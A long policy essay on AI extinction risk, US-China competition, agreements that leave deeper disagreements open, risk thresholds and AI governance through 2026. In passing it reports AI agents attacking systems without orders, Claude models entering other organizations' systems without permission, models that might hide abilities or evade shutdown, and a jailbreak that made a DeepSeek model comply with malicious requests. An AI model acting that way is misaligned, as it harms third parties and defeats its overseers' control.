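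Anthropic's figures on computing power suggest that the United States is in a strong position. Anthropic cites an analysis that expects the Chinese company Huawei to produce only 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Another estimate is that, with tighter export controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's whole AI sector. These figures support keeping the controls, but they also suggest that the United States has more room to slow down than talk of a close race implies. Anthropic answers that Chinese companies have kept up despite the shortage by using loopholes in the controls and distillation.

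Bauschard, who writes a newsletter about education and AI, doubts that one number can describe who is ahead. One country might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while the other has more AI in its factories and hospitals. He thinks a lead matters only if it is large and lasting enough to defeat the other side's defenses, for example in cyberattacks. He agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he objects that Amodei never shows how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. Drones, for example, also require minerals, factories, engineers and supply lines.

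This objection is partly about capability and partly about intentions. If only one Chinese victory in ten would lead to domination, a 30-point rise in China's chance of winning adds 3 points to the chance of domination. The forum post *ai and nationalism are a deadly combination* quotes Amodei describing China as "currently autocratic" and running "a high-tech surveillance state". Repression at home is a good reason to fear for people in China, but it doesn't show that the government plans to rule anyone else. Anthropic says China's army is already buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models for coordinating swarms of unmanned vehicles. That is evidence of military ambition, though the American military also wants the best AI it can get. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticizes the common assumption that whoever first builds human-level AI will win everything.

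People also disagree about whether China would build AI less safely. If it would, slowing down unilaterally might raise the total risk above 10%. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese companies had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In one test that used a common trick for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. This is good evidence about misuse but little evidence about loss of control. Amodei's claim that American companies are "carefully preventing" alignment risks fits badly with the rest of his essay, where he describes a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacking targets nobody had asked them to attack and says less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

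Inspectors could verify an agreement by counting AI chips and checking what they are running, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. The most advanced models need huge numbers of specialized chips, which only a few companies can make, and data centers that use too much electricity to hide easily. But the smuggling and remote access that Anthropic complains about show how hard it is to keep track of chips. Better algorithms may also let a hidden project do more with fewer chips, and inspections could expose military or commercial secrets. Nobody has tried such a system on this scale, so estimates of q, the chance of undetected cheating, are mostly guesswork, but the calculation above shows that q doesn't have to be close to zero.

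Racing may also carry a danger that the 10% doesn't include. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that China might move against Taiwan or sabotage American AI projects if it believed the United States was about to pull decisively ahead. Even if Washington saw its lead as time for safety work, Beijing could feel pressure to act before it was too late. If such a war is likely enough, a larger lead could increase the total risk.

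### How bad a rival's dominance would be

Two officials could agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether their country should slow AI development unilaterally, because they assign different values to r. Better intelligence about Chinese laboratories wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

The value of r depends heavily on how long the dominance would last. Anthropic argues that past dictatorships needed large numbers of people to watch and punish everyone else, and that AI could remove this need. If such a dictatorship covered the whole world and never ended, it might count as an existential catastrophe, and r could be close to 1. Much milder outcomes are also enough to rule out slowing down alone. The world government in MacAskill and Assadi's example made the future permanently 5% less valuable, which is more than one-thirtieth. But if the dominance ended after a century, someone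 who cares about the next million years would give it an r close to zero.

People who count only those now alive might reason differently, because extinction would kill everyone, while most people would probably survive under a dominant rival, with less freedom. They will choose a high r if they would risk death to escape a dictatorship, and a low one if they mainly want their children to live.

The conclusion also depends on who is judging. A Chinese official can make the same calculation about American dominance and conclude that China must not slow down alone. Someone in Kenya may dislike the prospect of either country's dominance about equally. A shift of 30 points from one to the other then makes no difference to her, and she should want either country to slow down, even alone, if that lowers the risk of extinction by one point.

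Her view has little influence on a plan that starts with a group of democracies and brings in other countries later. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* criticizes Amodei's approach on these grounds, since a biological weapon or an AI out of control would threaten members and non-members alike. It adds that leaving out much of the world makes it harder to verify compliance and get the rules accepted. Amodei could reply that a small group can agree sooner, which matters if the danger is only months away. But by his own argument, a small group can't slow down by more than its lead unless the country it left out slows down too.

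## When agreement on survival is enough to settle a policy

Two officials who disagree about extinction may both want AI companies to report serious incidents to the government. One wants to know whether developers are losing control of their models, and the other whether foreign spies are stealing them. They can vote for the same rule without either persuading the other.

In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, Sunstein (1994) calls this an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people accept a measure for different reasons and leave the deeper question open. His examples include laws that protect endangered species. Some supporters think people have obligations to nature, while others want stable ecosystems or hope that an obscure species will provide a medicine.

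The commission that wrote sentencing guidelines for American federal judges was a harder case. Some people urged it to rank crimes by how much punishment they deserved, but its seven members disagreed about the ranking. Others wanted sentences that deterred crime at a reasonable cost, but nobody had evidence linking small differences in punishment to the amount of crime. The commission gave up on finding a theory and started from the average sentences judges had been giving. Sunstein admits that this method can preserve old mistakes, including any prejudice in the judges' sentencing.

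People can also agree on a general principle and disagree about what it requires. Legislators may all want a regulation to provide "a margin of safety" but leave an agency that had no part in the deal to decide how wide it should be. The 2023 sentence on extinction is an agreement of this kind. Sunstein is more interested in agreement on particular decisions, and thinks one of its advantages is that the losing side loses less. For example, someone who thinks AI could never kill everyone can lose a vote on incident reporting without admitting that it could.

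### Consensus and truce

An agreement that suits everyone today may not last. Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, asked whether each side would still keep to an agreement if it became the strongest. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century would not have, because both believed that rulers should enforce the true religion. They tolerated each other only while neither could win. Rawls calls such a truce a modus vivendi. In an overlapping consensus, each group supports a principle for its own moral reasons and continues to support it when power shifts.

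A country that pulls ahead in AI has as much reason as before to avoid extinction, because an AI that kills everyone also kills the people who built it. Agreement on survival may therefore last even if it is more like a truce, although Rawls thought that any consensus based only on self-interest was fragile. Thomas Hobbes appealed to the fear of death because he saw no other common ground in a divided society.

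The shared aim of avoiding extinction can therefore outlast a deal based on it. Suppose the United States and China both agree to slow down because neither is confident of winning. If one then gains a two-year lead, it may decide that winning is worth some extra danger and end the deal, even though both countries still fear extinction. A government that thought it wrong to impose such a risk on the rest of humanity would keep to the deal whether or not it was ahead.

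If the danger is greatest over a few years, a truce may be enough, since it only has to last that long. Rawls also thought a truce could become a consensus, as people who had tolerated each other reluctantly came to value toleration for itself. But he expected this to take generations, and he was writing about citizens of a democracy, who share a constitution and so start with much more in common than rival governments do.

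### Bridging two camps in AI policy

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied Sunstein's idea to a dispute between AI policy researchers who worked on present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those who worried about much more capable systems. They thought the two camps could agree on particular policies while keeping their different reasons. They recommended this approach when a dispute could not be resolved soon but somebody had to act soon.

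They suggested four areas for such agreements: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, rules for military AI, protection against AI-generated disinformation, and limits on opaque systems that steer people's behavior. For example, one camp might worry about disinformation because of the next election, and the other because a badly misinformed society might be unable to respond to a later catastrophe.

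Their evidence that unity helps comes from three older technologies. Scientists who opposed missile defenses in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete goals and helped prepare the way for a 1972 treaty that limited those defenses. Biologists set shared standards for genetic engineering at a conference in 1975. Nanotechnology researchers may have lost influence by quarreling in public in the early 2000s. These cases were hand-picked, so they make it plausible that unity made the difference but can't show that it did.

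Stix and Maas also point out that these agreements are brittle, because nobody has worked out their limits. Two camps might both support a ban on autonomous weapons, one to protect civilians and the other to prevent accidental wars. If engineers then built a weapon that hit fewer civilians than human soldiers do, the first camp might drop its support. An early agreement can also cut short a debate that would have led both camps to a better policy. The claim that there is no time for that debate is open to dispute.

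Stix and Maas's last objection, about vagueness, applies most directly to extinction. They contrast a certification scheme that specifies its safety tests with the principle that "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development". They think agreement on the principle alone would discourage further argument without producing a policy. The 2023 sentence on extinction is similarly vague, though it hasn't ended the argument between Bengio and Amodei.

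### When the size of the risk stops mattering

Disagreement about p(doom) changes a decision only if it puts people on opposite sides of a break-even point. Jones values a life at $10 million. At that value, a measure that costs each person $900, or about 1% of annual US GDP per person, breaks even if it lowers everyone's risk of death by 0.009 percentage points (900/10,000,000). A measure that costs $10,000 each has to lower it by 0.1 points. If either measure would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction, the first breaks even at a p(doom) of 0.09% and the second at 1%.

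| Estimated risk | Reduction in percentage points | Value per person | Accept at $900? | Accept at $10,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.001 | $100 | No | No |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | $1,000 | Yes | No |
| 5% | 0.5 | $50,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 25% | 2.5 | $250,000 | Yes | Yes |

One person's estimate of 25% is 250 times another's 0.1%, yet both should accept the $900 measure, though the less worried of the two only just. In general, if a measure costs c per person and removes a fraction f of the risk, it is worthwhile for anyone whose estimate p0 satisfies

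p0 > c / (f × $10 million).

The cutoff is 0.09% for the $900 measure and 1% for the $10,000 one. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% and the AI researchers' median of 5% are both above 0.09%, so the two groups have no reason to argue about the $900 measure. They should disagree about the $10,000 one, because only the researchers' median is above 1%.

These figures count only people now alive. Someone who also cares about future generations has a lower cutoff and would support the $900 measure for a different reason. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes. They add that democratic governments can't base policy on the longtermist argument, because it would also justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation. The two arguments lead to different conclusions when a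 measure is expensive enough. At $300,000 per person, someone who put the risk at 25% and counted only people now alive would reject the measure, while a longtermist with the same estimate would accept it.

### When people disagree about what a measure does

The table assumes that everyone expects the measure to reduce the risk by a tenth. The measure is worth nothing to someone who thinks it has no effect, and someone like Farid, who expected less careful developers to overtake the others during a delay, may think it increases the risk. If people expect it to increase the risk by a tenth, those with higher estimates of the risk will oppose it more strongly, so the people who fear AI most can be the strongest opponents of one another's policies. At an estimate of 25%, the added risk is as bad as losing $250,000 per person, compared with $1,000 at 0.1%.

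Many people are simply unsure. Let q be the chance that the measure removes a tenth of the risk, and 1 − q the chance that it adds a tenth. The expected reduction is

(2q − 1) × 0.1 × p0.

Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% has to be more than 95% confident that the $900 measure helps before accepting it, while someone who puts the risk at 25% needs to be only slightly more than 50% confident. So a worried person can reasonably support a policy on evidence that a skeptic reasonably finds inadequate, even if they agree on how strong the evidence is.

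### Sorting measures by the agreement they need

| Measure | What supporters have to agree on | What they can disagree about |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting and outside evaluation | The information is worth a small cost, and someone can handle it safely | How large the risk is |
| Conditional commitments | Which evidence counts, who judges it and what follows | How likely the evidence is to appear |
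| Speed limits | The extra time would lower the risk by enough to justify the delay | The exact risk, and why it matters |
| Prohibition | The benefits are worth giving up, or developers must prove safety first | Whether the risk is 1% or 90%, if they agree on the burden of proof |

If reporting and evaluation cost $10 per person, they have to lower the risk by only one in a million to be worthwhile. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% should accept them if they would remove a thousandth of it. A skeptic may even welcome outside tests, expecting them to find nothing alarming. Opponents may worry that evaluators will leak secrets, that paperwork will favor large companies, or that reporting is the first step toward a ban. The information also lowers the risk only if somebody acts on it, which can revive the disagreements that the reporting rule avoided.

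In a conditional commitment, the parties promise now to take a costly step later if agreed evidence appears. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, the median skeptic would have raised their estimate of catastrophe from about 0.1% to 1% if testers found by 2030 that AI could replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Suppose a measure costs $5,000 per person and removes a tenth of the risk, so that it is worth taking only if the risk exceeds 0.5%. The skeptic should reject it today but accept it after such a finding. The skeptics put the chance of that finding at only 1%, so the promise would have an expected cost to them of about $50 per person.

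The concerned participants would have wanted the same measure immediately, and for them a conditional promise is much worse than that, though better than nothing. They saw a 75% chance that testers would not find these abilities by 2030, and even in that case they would have put the risk at 23%.

They would also have to trust the skeptics to admit that the condition had been met. Rawls wrote that agreement on a conception of justice is worthless without agreed rules for assessing evidence, and the same is true of these promises. If a model copied itself in a test where engineers had switched off some safeguards, one side could call that proof while the other called the test unrealistic. The parties therefore need to decide beforehand which tests count, who runs them and how quickly action must follow. Even then, an AI that could hide its abilities might never trigger the promise.

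Supporters of a speed limit need to agree on more, including how many deaths AI would have prevented during the delay. About 0.8% of the world's population dies each year. If AI would have prevented half of those deaths, a one-year delay raises the average person's risk of dying by 0.4 percentage points, and the limit has to lower the risk of extinction by more than that to be worthwhile. If AI would have prevented only one death in a hundred, the threshold falls to 0.008 points. Suppose again that the limit would remove a tenth of the risk. Someone who puts the risk at 25% should support the limit in both cases, but someone who puts it at 1% should support it only in the second.

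Supporters of a prohibition have to accept losing the technology's benefits while the ban lasts, and agree on how to enforce it and when to end it. The 2025 statement on superintelligence puts the burden of proof on developers, so its supporters can disagree about how likely extinction is. But people who compare expected values won't accept that burden of proof just because they want humanity to survive.

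The order in the table isn't fixed. A Chinese official might find a joint speed limit easier to accept than American evaluators inside a Chinese laboratory.

### How the climate convention got its number

Governments have tried agreeing on an aim first and settling the details later. In 1992 they agreed to stabilize greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system", but they did not define that level, as Carbon Brief's *Two degrees* notes. In the preamble to the *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, they acknowledged many uncertainties in the predictions and recognized that some measures made economic sense anyway, so a government that doubted the forecasts could support those measures too.

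Science alone could not determine how much warming to allow. The review *Article 2 of the UNFCCC* reports that specific examples of dangerous change suggested limits from 1 to 4 °C. *The 2 °C Global Temperature Target* (Gao, Gao and Zhang, 2017) explains that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses the science for governments, has never said how much warming is unacceptable. One reason is that the answer depends partly on value judgments.

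Politicians eventually chose 2 °C. The figure had a loose scientific origin. Early researchers often studied the effect of doubling carbon dioxide, and in a 1967 model, doubling it caused about 2 °C of warming. The Council of the European Union adopted the limit in 1996 without giving a reason, according to Gao and colleagues. The G8, a group of large economies, failed to agree on a temperature goal in 2005. In 2009, governments wrote 2 °C into the Copenhagen Accord, which had no legal force, and a year later they wrote it into the Cancún Agreements.

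The limit became part of a treaty only in 2015, 23 years after the convention. In the Paris Agreement, governments committed to holding warming well below 2 °C and trying to limit it to 1.5 °C. Small island states had pressed for the lower figure because they thought 2 °C would still endanger them.

Governments accepted other climate duties long before they agreed on a temperature limit. The 1992 convention required every member to publish an inventory of its emissions and a program for addressing them. The later Kyoto Protocol set binding emission targets for the developed countries that joined. Sunstein's commissioners similarly agreed on sentences without a theory of punishment.

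### What the climate aim did and did not bind states to do

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on states' duties under these treaties. It held that the convention's other provisions should be read in light of the 1992 aim, and that the Kyoto and Paris agreements made the convention's general duties more specific. So even a vague aim had some legal effect, because judges could use it to interpret the duties that came with it. According to ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025), the Court also treated 1.5 °C as the primary goal, relying on science and on later decisions by the member states.

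Under the Paris Agreement, each country writes its own climate plan, and each new plan must be more demanding than the last. IISD's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025) describes the International Court of Justice's view that the plans together must be capable of achieving the agreement's temperature goal. But a country's duty to carry out its plan is a duty of conduct, which requires it to take the necessary measures with due diligence, according to *The ICJ’s Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States*. A country that makes a serious effort and misses its target has therefore not necessarily broken the treaty.

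The temperature goal also doesn't determine how much each country should cut its emissions. Gao and colleagues say that agreeing on how to share responsibility for the cuts is a huge challenge. The Court's opinion isn't binding on governments, as Carbon Brief's *ICJ* notes, and the United States has withdrawn from the Paris Agreement.

Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than half in the three decades after 1992. They might have risen faster without the climate convention, but governments still added to a danger they had all agreed to prevent.

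AI would be harder to govern this way. Nobody can measure the yearly probability of extinction as scientists measure the temperature, and governments couldn't set a stricter limit after an extinction, as they can after missing a climate target. If the danger is as close as Amodei fears, 23 years is also far too long to wait for a limit. Governments could still begin with reporting, as climate negotiators did. But they would have to choose a tolerable risk of extinction themselves, because AI researchers can't discover one, just as climate scientists couldn't discover a tolerable amount of warming.

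### Whether an aim that nobody opposes constrains anybody

A skeptic could draw a harsher lesson from the climate record. No AI company plans to cause extinction, so agreeing to avoid it doesn't rule out any company's plans. Companies can cite survival as a reason either to race, so that careful people build advanced AI first, or to stop, because stopping is safest. A company can then sign a statement about survival without changing its plans, and signing may help it look responsible.

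One reply is that a shared aim changes what people have to justify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* quotes Rawls as writing that justification "proceeds from what is, or can be, held in common". An executive who has signed a statement about extinction can't dismiss the subject as somebody else's concern. They have to argue that the risk is low, that their plan reduces it or that the benefits are worth it, and others can then check that argument for mistakes.

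The skeptic can fairly respond that this burden is easy to meet if companies judge their own arguments. A company can offer the justification that "if we stop, someone worse will build it," which outsiders can't easily test. Rawls warned that people with conflicting interests become highly suspicious of one another when political arguments depend on complex and speculative calculations. Estimates of p(doom) and of a rival's intentions are similarly speculative.

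People who share an aim can agree on procedures even when they can't agree on a policy. They can decide who will assess a company's argument, what the company has to show and how soon it has to answer objections. The 1992 UN climate convention gave governments regular meetings, a way to agree on methods for counting emissions, and the power to adopt further agreements. A similar arrangement for AI would constrain even a company that believed its plan was the safest, because the company would no longer be the only judge of that plan. It would also give a lot of power to whoever ran it, so companies that readily sign a statement about extinction may fight hard over who appoints the evaluators.

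## What agreement on extinction risk has changed in policy since 2023

Five months after the one-sentence statement on extinction, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. The governments acknowledged that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and they promised to study the risks together and keep meeting. They did not mention extinction, set a limit on risk or take on any legal duty.

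The summit improved governments' knowledge of AI more than it changed the models companies build. Britain and the United States announced institutes to test AI models, and several leading companies agreed to let governments test their newest models before release. The summit also led to an international scientific report on AI safety, which Bengio chairs. Political support was less durable. Two days before the summit, President Biden had ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, but Trump revoked that order on the day he returned to office in January 2025.

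### The limit each company sets for itself

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless reduced, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The group included the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and other companies joined later. But each company chose its own thresholds, nobody had the power to check them, and there was no penalty for breaking the promise. Evaluators later read the published frameworks and found that none included an acceptable probability of catastrophe.

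Anthropic and OpenAI published frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind published one a few days before the Seoul summit. The effect of the Seoul promise is therefore clearest at Amazon, Meta and xAI, which published theirs in the weeks before the February 2025 deadline, though xAI's was only a draft. The promise to stop is harder to believe, given the complaint that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its own commitment to stop unilaterally.

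At the Seoul summit, 27 countries and the European Union also said they would work on common thresholds for severe AI risk, with proposals due before the next summit. That summit, held in Paris in February 2025, produced no thresholds, and the United States and Britain refused to sign its final statement.

### Laws in Europe and California

The EU's AI Act binds companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. It places extra duties on the makers of the most capable models, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations is one of them. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to meet those duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show that it complies in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

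Under that chapter, a company must assess four dangers: help with making weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control. It must decide in advance how much of each risk is acceptable, leave a margin for error, and continue with development or release only if the risk is acceptable. This is close to the Seoul promise, except that the AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission has been able to impose those fines since August 2026. Companies still write their own criteria, mostly as levels of capability, but the Commission can now object if the criteria are too lax.

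In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain causes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and contains no such prohibition.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few listed dangers, such as a model that evades its developer's control. The largest developers must publish and follow a framework that explains their thresholds for such risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger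 of death or serious injury.

The law therefore specifies how severe a harm must be but not how likely. One company could accept a 1% chance of such a disaster, and another only a one-in-a-million chance. A company can also loosen its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The largest penalty is $1 million per violation, while the largest European fine for a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue would be $1.5 billion. Even so, California now legally requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, which was previously voluntary.

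### The White House accord

US federal policy began to change in the spring of 2026, well before the September argument about extinction. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's renamed testing institute, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. In June, Trump signed an executive order that gives the government access to the most advanced models 30 days before their release. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that an earlier draft required 90 days' access and Trump had shelved the order less than two weeks before he signed it.

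The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon are not on the list.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and after release, and an internal team should check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator should then check it independently, and an independent committee of the company's board should make sure any problems get fixed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

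None of the four layers includes a level of risk at which a company has to stop, so the accord is weaker than the Seoul commitments in that respect. It also creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves, though the text allows that governments might eventually turn the measures into law.

The administration followed up in early October, when Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). The task force had adopted a charter by the middle of the month (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026). It also told the companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a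 120-day clock*, 2026).

In December the companies accepted their first deadlines, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, each is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, each should have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The deadlines remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet every date and release its next model before an auditor has reported any findings.

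Hiring an auditor may add little at Anthropic, which already had METR researchers working inside it. It could matter more at a company that has never let outsiders examine its controls.

### The incident channel with China

Four days before the accord, during Xi's visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the nearly identical sentences that the two governments published about this. The main difference is that the American version has "SI" where the Chinese one has "AI". In those sentences, neither government defines an incident, promises to report one or accepts any limit on development. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to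 set up a new AI safety* (2026).

Such a channel could still prevent a disaster. If a swarm of American AI agents attacked Chinese hospitals without anyone's orders, Washington could tell Beijing it was an accident before Beijing retaliated. That would lower the risk of war, but not the risk that somebody builds an AI nobody can control. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before they agreed to limit their long-range missiles.

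China and the US didn't need to share a view of AI's dangers to agree on opening a communication channel about it. Trump dismisses the danger more readily than Xi does, according to Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026). This is what Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement, in which the parties agree on what to do without agreeing on why. A government that worries only about hacking has as much use for the channel as one that worries about extinction.

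### Support for slowing down and the antitrust suit

Chen (2026) reports in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, endorsed Amodei's September call to slow AI development. Their endorsements don't settle how much to slow down or when to start. Musk's record is a reason for caution about his endorsement, because he signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause and launched xAI a few months later.

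On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, alleging that public support for a slowdown from the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

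The suit may well fail. American law forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade, but the Supreme Court held in 2007 that acting alike is not enough to show an agreement. Executives who praise the same idea in public have done less than that. A real agreement to slow down would be at greater legal risk. In 1978, the Court rejected a professional society of engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would lead to unsafe structures. Under the law, competition is presumed to be good, and competitors may not decide otherwise.

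An AI company that slows down alone may hardly change the total risk, but companies that agree to slow down together may break the law. Congress could avoid this problem by imposing a speed limit on all of them. A formal exemption is another possibility, but most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed one, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. The chairman of the FTC, which helps enforce antitrust law, is on the White House task force. That might reassure companies that attend the accord's meetings, but it doesn't stop private lawsuits.

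### Amodei's proposals and a six-week delay

In his November essay, Amodei moved from asking companies to slow down to asking Congress to make them. He proposed that a federal law include five things:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with little human involvement
- pacing of frontier development in general

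Amodei also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance with it to protect companies from lawsuits over harm caused by their negligence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both points but disputes the reasoning behind the essay. Amodei has to believe that competent, fairly cautious companies can make the risk acceptably small, since Anthropic's strategy depends on it. Mowshowitz considers even the best practice Anthropic hopes to spread "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. If he is right, a law that made every company behave like Anthropic would still leave the risk too high.

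Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. The company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable, and it had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. These measures bind only Anthropic, which can change them. He wrote that the company would stop altogether if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, though Anthropic would make that judgment itself.

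The AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect is probably this small partly because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue and its rivals haven't stopped. If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, as in one of Bostrom's scenarios, three extra days would remove less than a thousandth of the risk. Someone who puts the risk at 10% would expect it to fall by less than 0.01 percentage points. If every leading company delayed and dangerous capabilities arrived a full six weeks later, it would fall by about 0.12 points.

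This calculation leaves out anything Anthropic's staff achieve during the six weeks. For example, they might improve security enough to prevent the theft of a dangerous model. The delay also sets a precedent that other companies could copy, which is what Amodei means by a "Race to the Top", but the delay itself provides very little extra time.

### What would make a developer stop

Members of Congress have proposed stronger measures. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes further. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) says it would outlaw superintelligence and any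 system with one of several "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development.

| Proposal | What would stop a model | Who decides | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | A finding that it is dangerous | The regulator, without binding federal safety standards | Not law |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Failure to win approval before release | The regulator | Not law |
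| SAFE AI Act | A finding that it is dangerous, or a limit on how fast capabilities may grow | The regulator, with evaluators inside the companies | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence or a listed precursor trait | Congress, through the definitions in the law | Introduced in September, not law |

Suppose a regulator will accept a 1% risk of catastrophe from a new model. The developer estimates the risk at 0.2%, while government evaluators can only narrow it to between 0.5% and 3%.

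When the evidence doesn't clearly show whether a model's risk is above or below 1%, its release can depend on the burden of proof, even if the regulator's risk tolerance stays the same. Under the FRONTIER Act, the regulator would have to find the model dangerous to block it. If that takes clear evidence that the risk is above 1%, the model goes ahead. Under the MONITOR Act, the developer needs approval, and if that takes clear evidence that the risk is below 1%, the model stays unreleased. But requiring approval before release doesn't by itself prevent a company from using a model internally to design the next one, which is where many researchers expect the danger to begin.

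The draft SAFE AI Act would let evaluators see a model during development and let the government slow the growth of capabilities before anyone had built the most dangerous system. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. However, most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in March 2027, those measures would begin in September 2028, a year after the latest date in Amodei's warning about AI agents taking over the internet.

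The Sanders and Casar bill would not require anyone to estimate the risk. A model with a precursor trait would be illegal even if the developer and the government agreed that its chance of causing a catastrophe was one in a million. This avoids arguments about probabilities but shifts the dispute to which traits should be on the list. One objection, reflected in the title of Reason's article, is that the list would cover systems people already use.

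The proposals overlap more than their supporters suggest. In November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Amodei, who opposes a pause, wants to limit how fast recursive self-improvement proceeds. Both could support the same clause while disagreeing about whether anyone should ever build superintelligence.

All of these proposals belong to a Congress that ends in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

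### Other explanations for the changes

Governments and companies might have done much of this without agreeing on extinction. The security incidents of 2026 are the best alternative explanation for the accord. Mascellino connects the accord's clause against models that hack other systems to disclosures by three of the companies that signed it. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organizations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had also reported incidents. Someone who thinks extinction is impossible would still want companies to prevent such incidents. But the incidents can't explain the Bletchley and Seoul texts, which came years earlier.

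Public anger over jobs and electricity bills came before the extinction debate reached most voters, as Axios noted in September. It has led to separate policies, including a March pledge by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies that new data centers would not raise household electricity prices (White House, *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down*, 2026). When Trump presented the voluntary AI safety accord in September, he also backed building more data centers (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026). The anger probably made politicians more willing to regulate AI, but it doesn't explain why they chose safety auditors.

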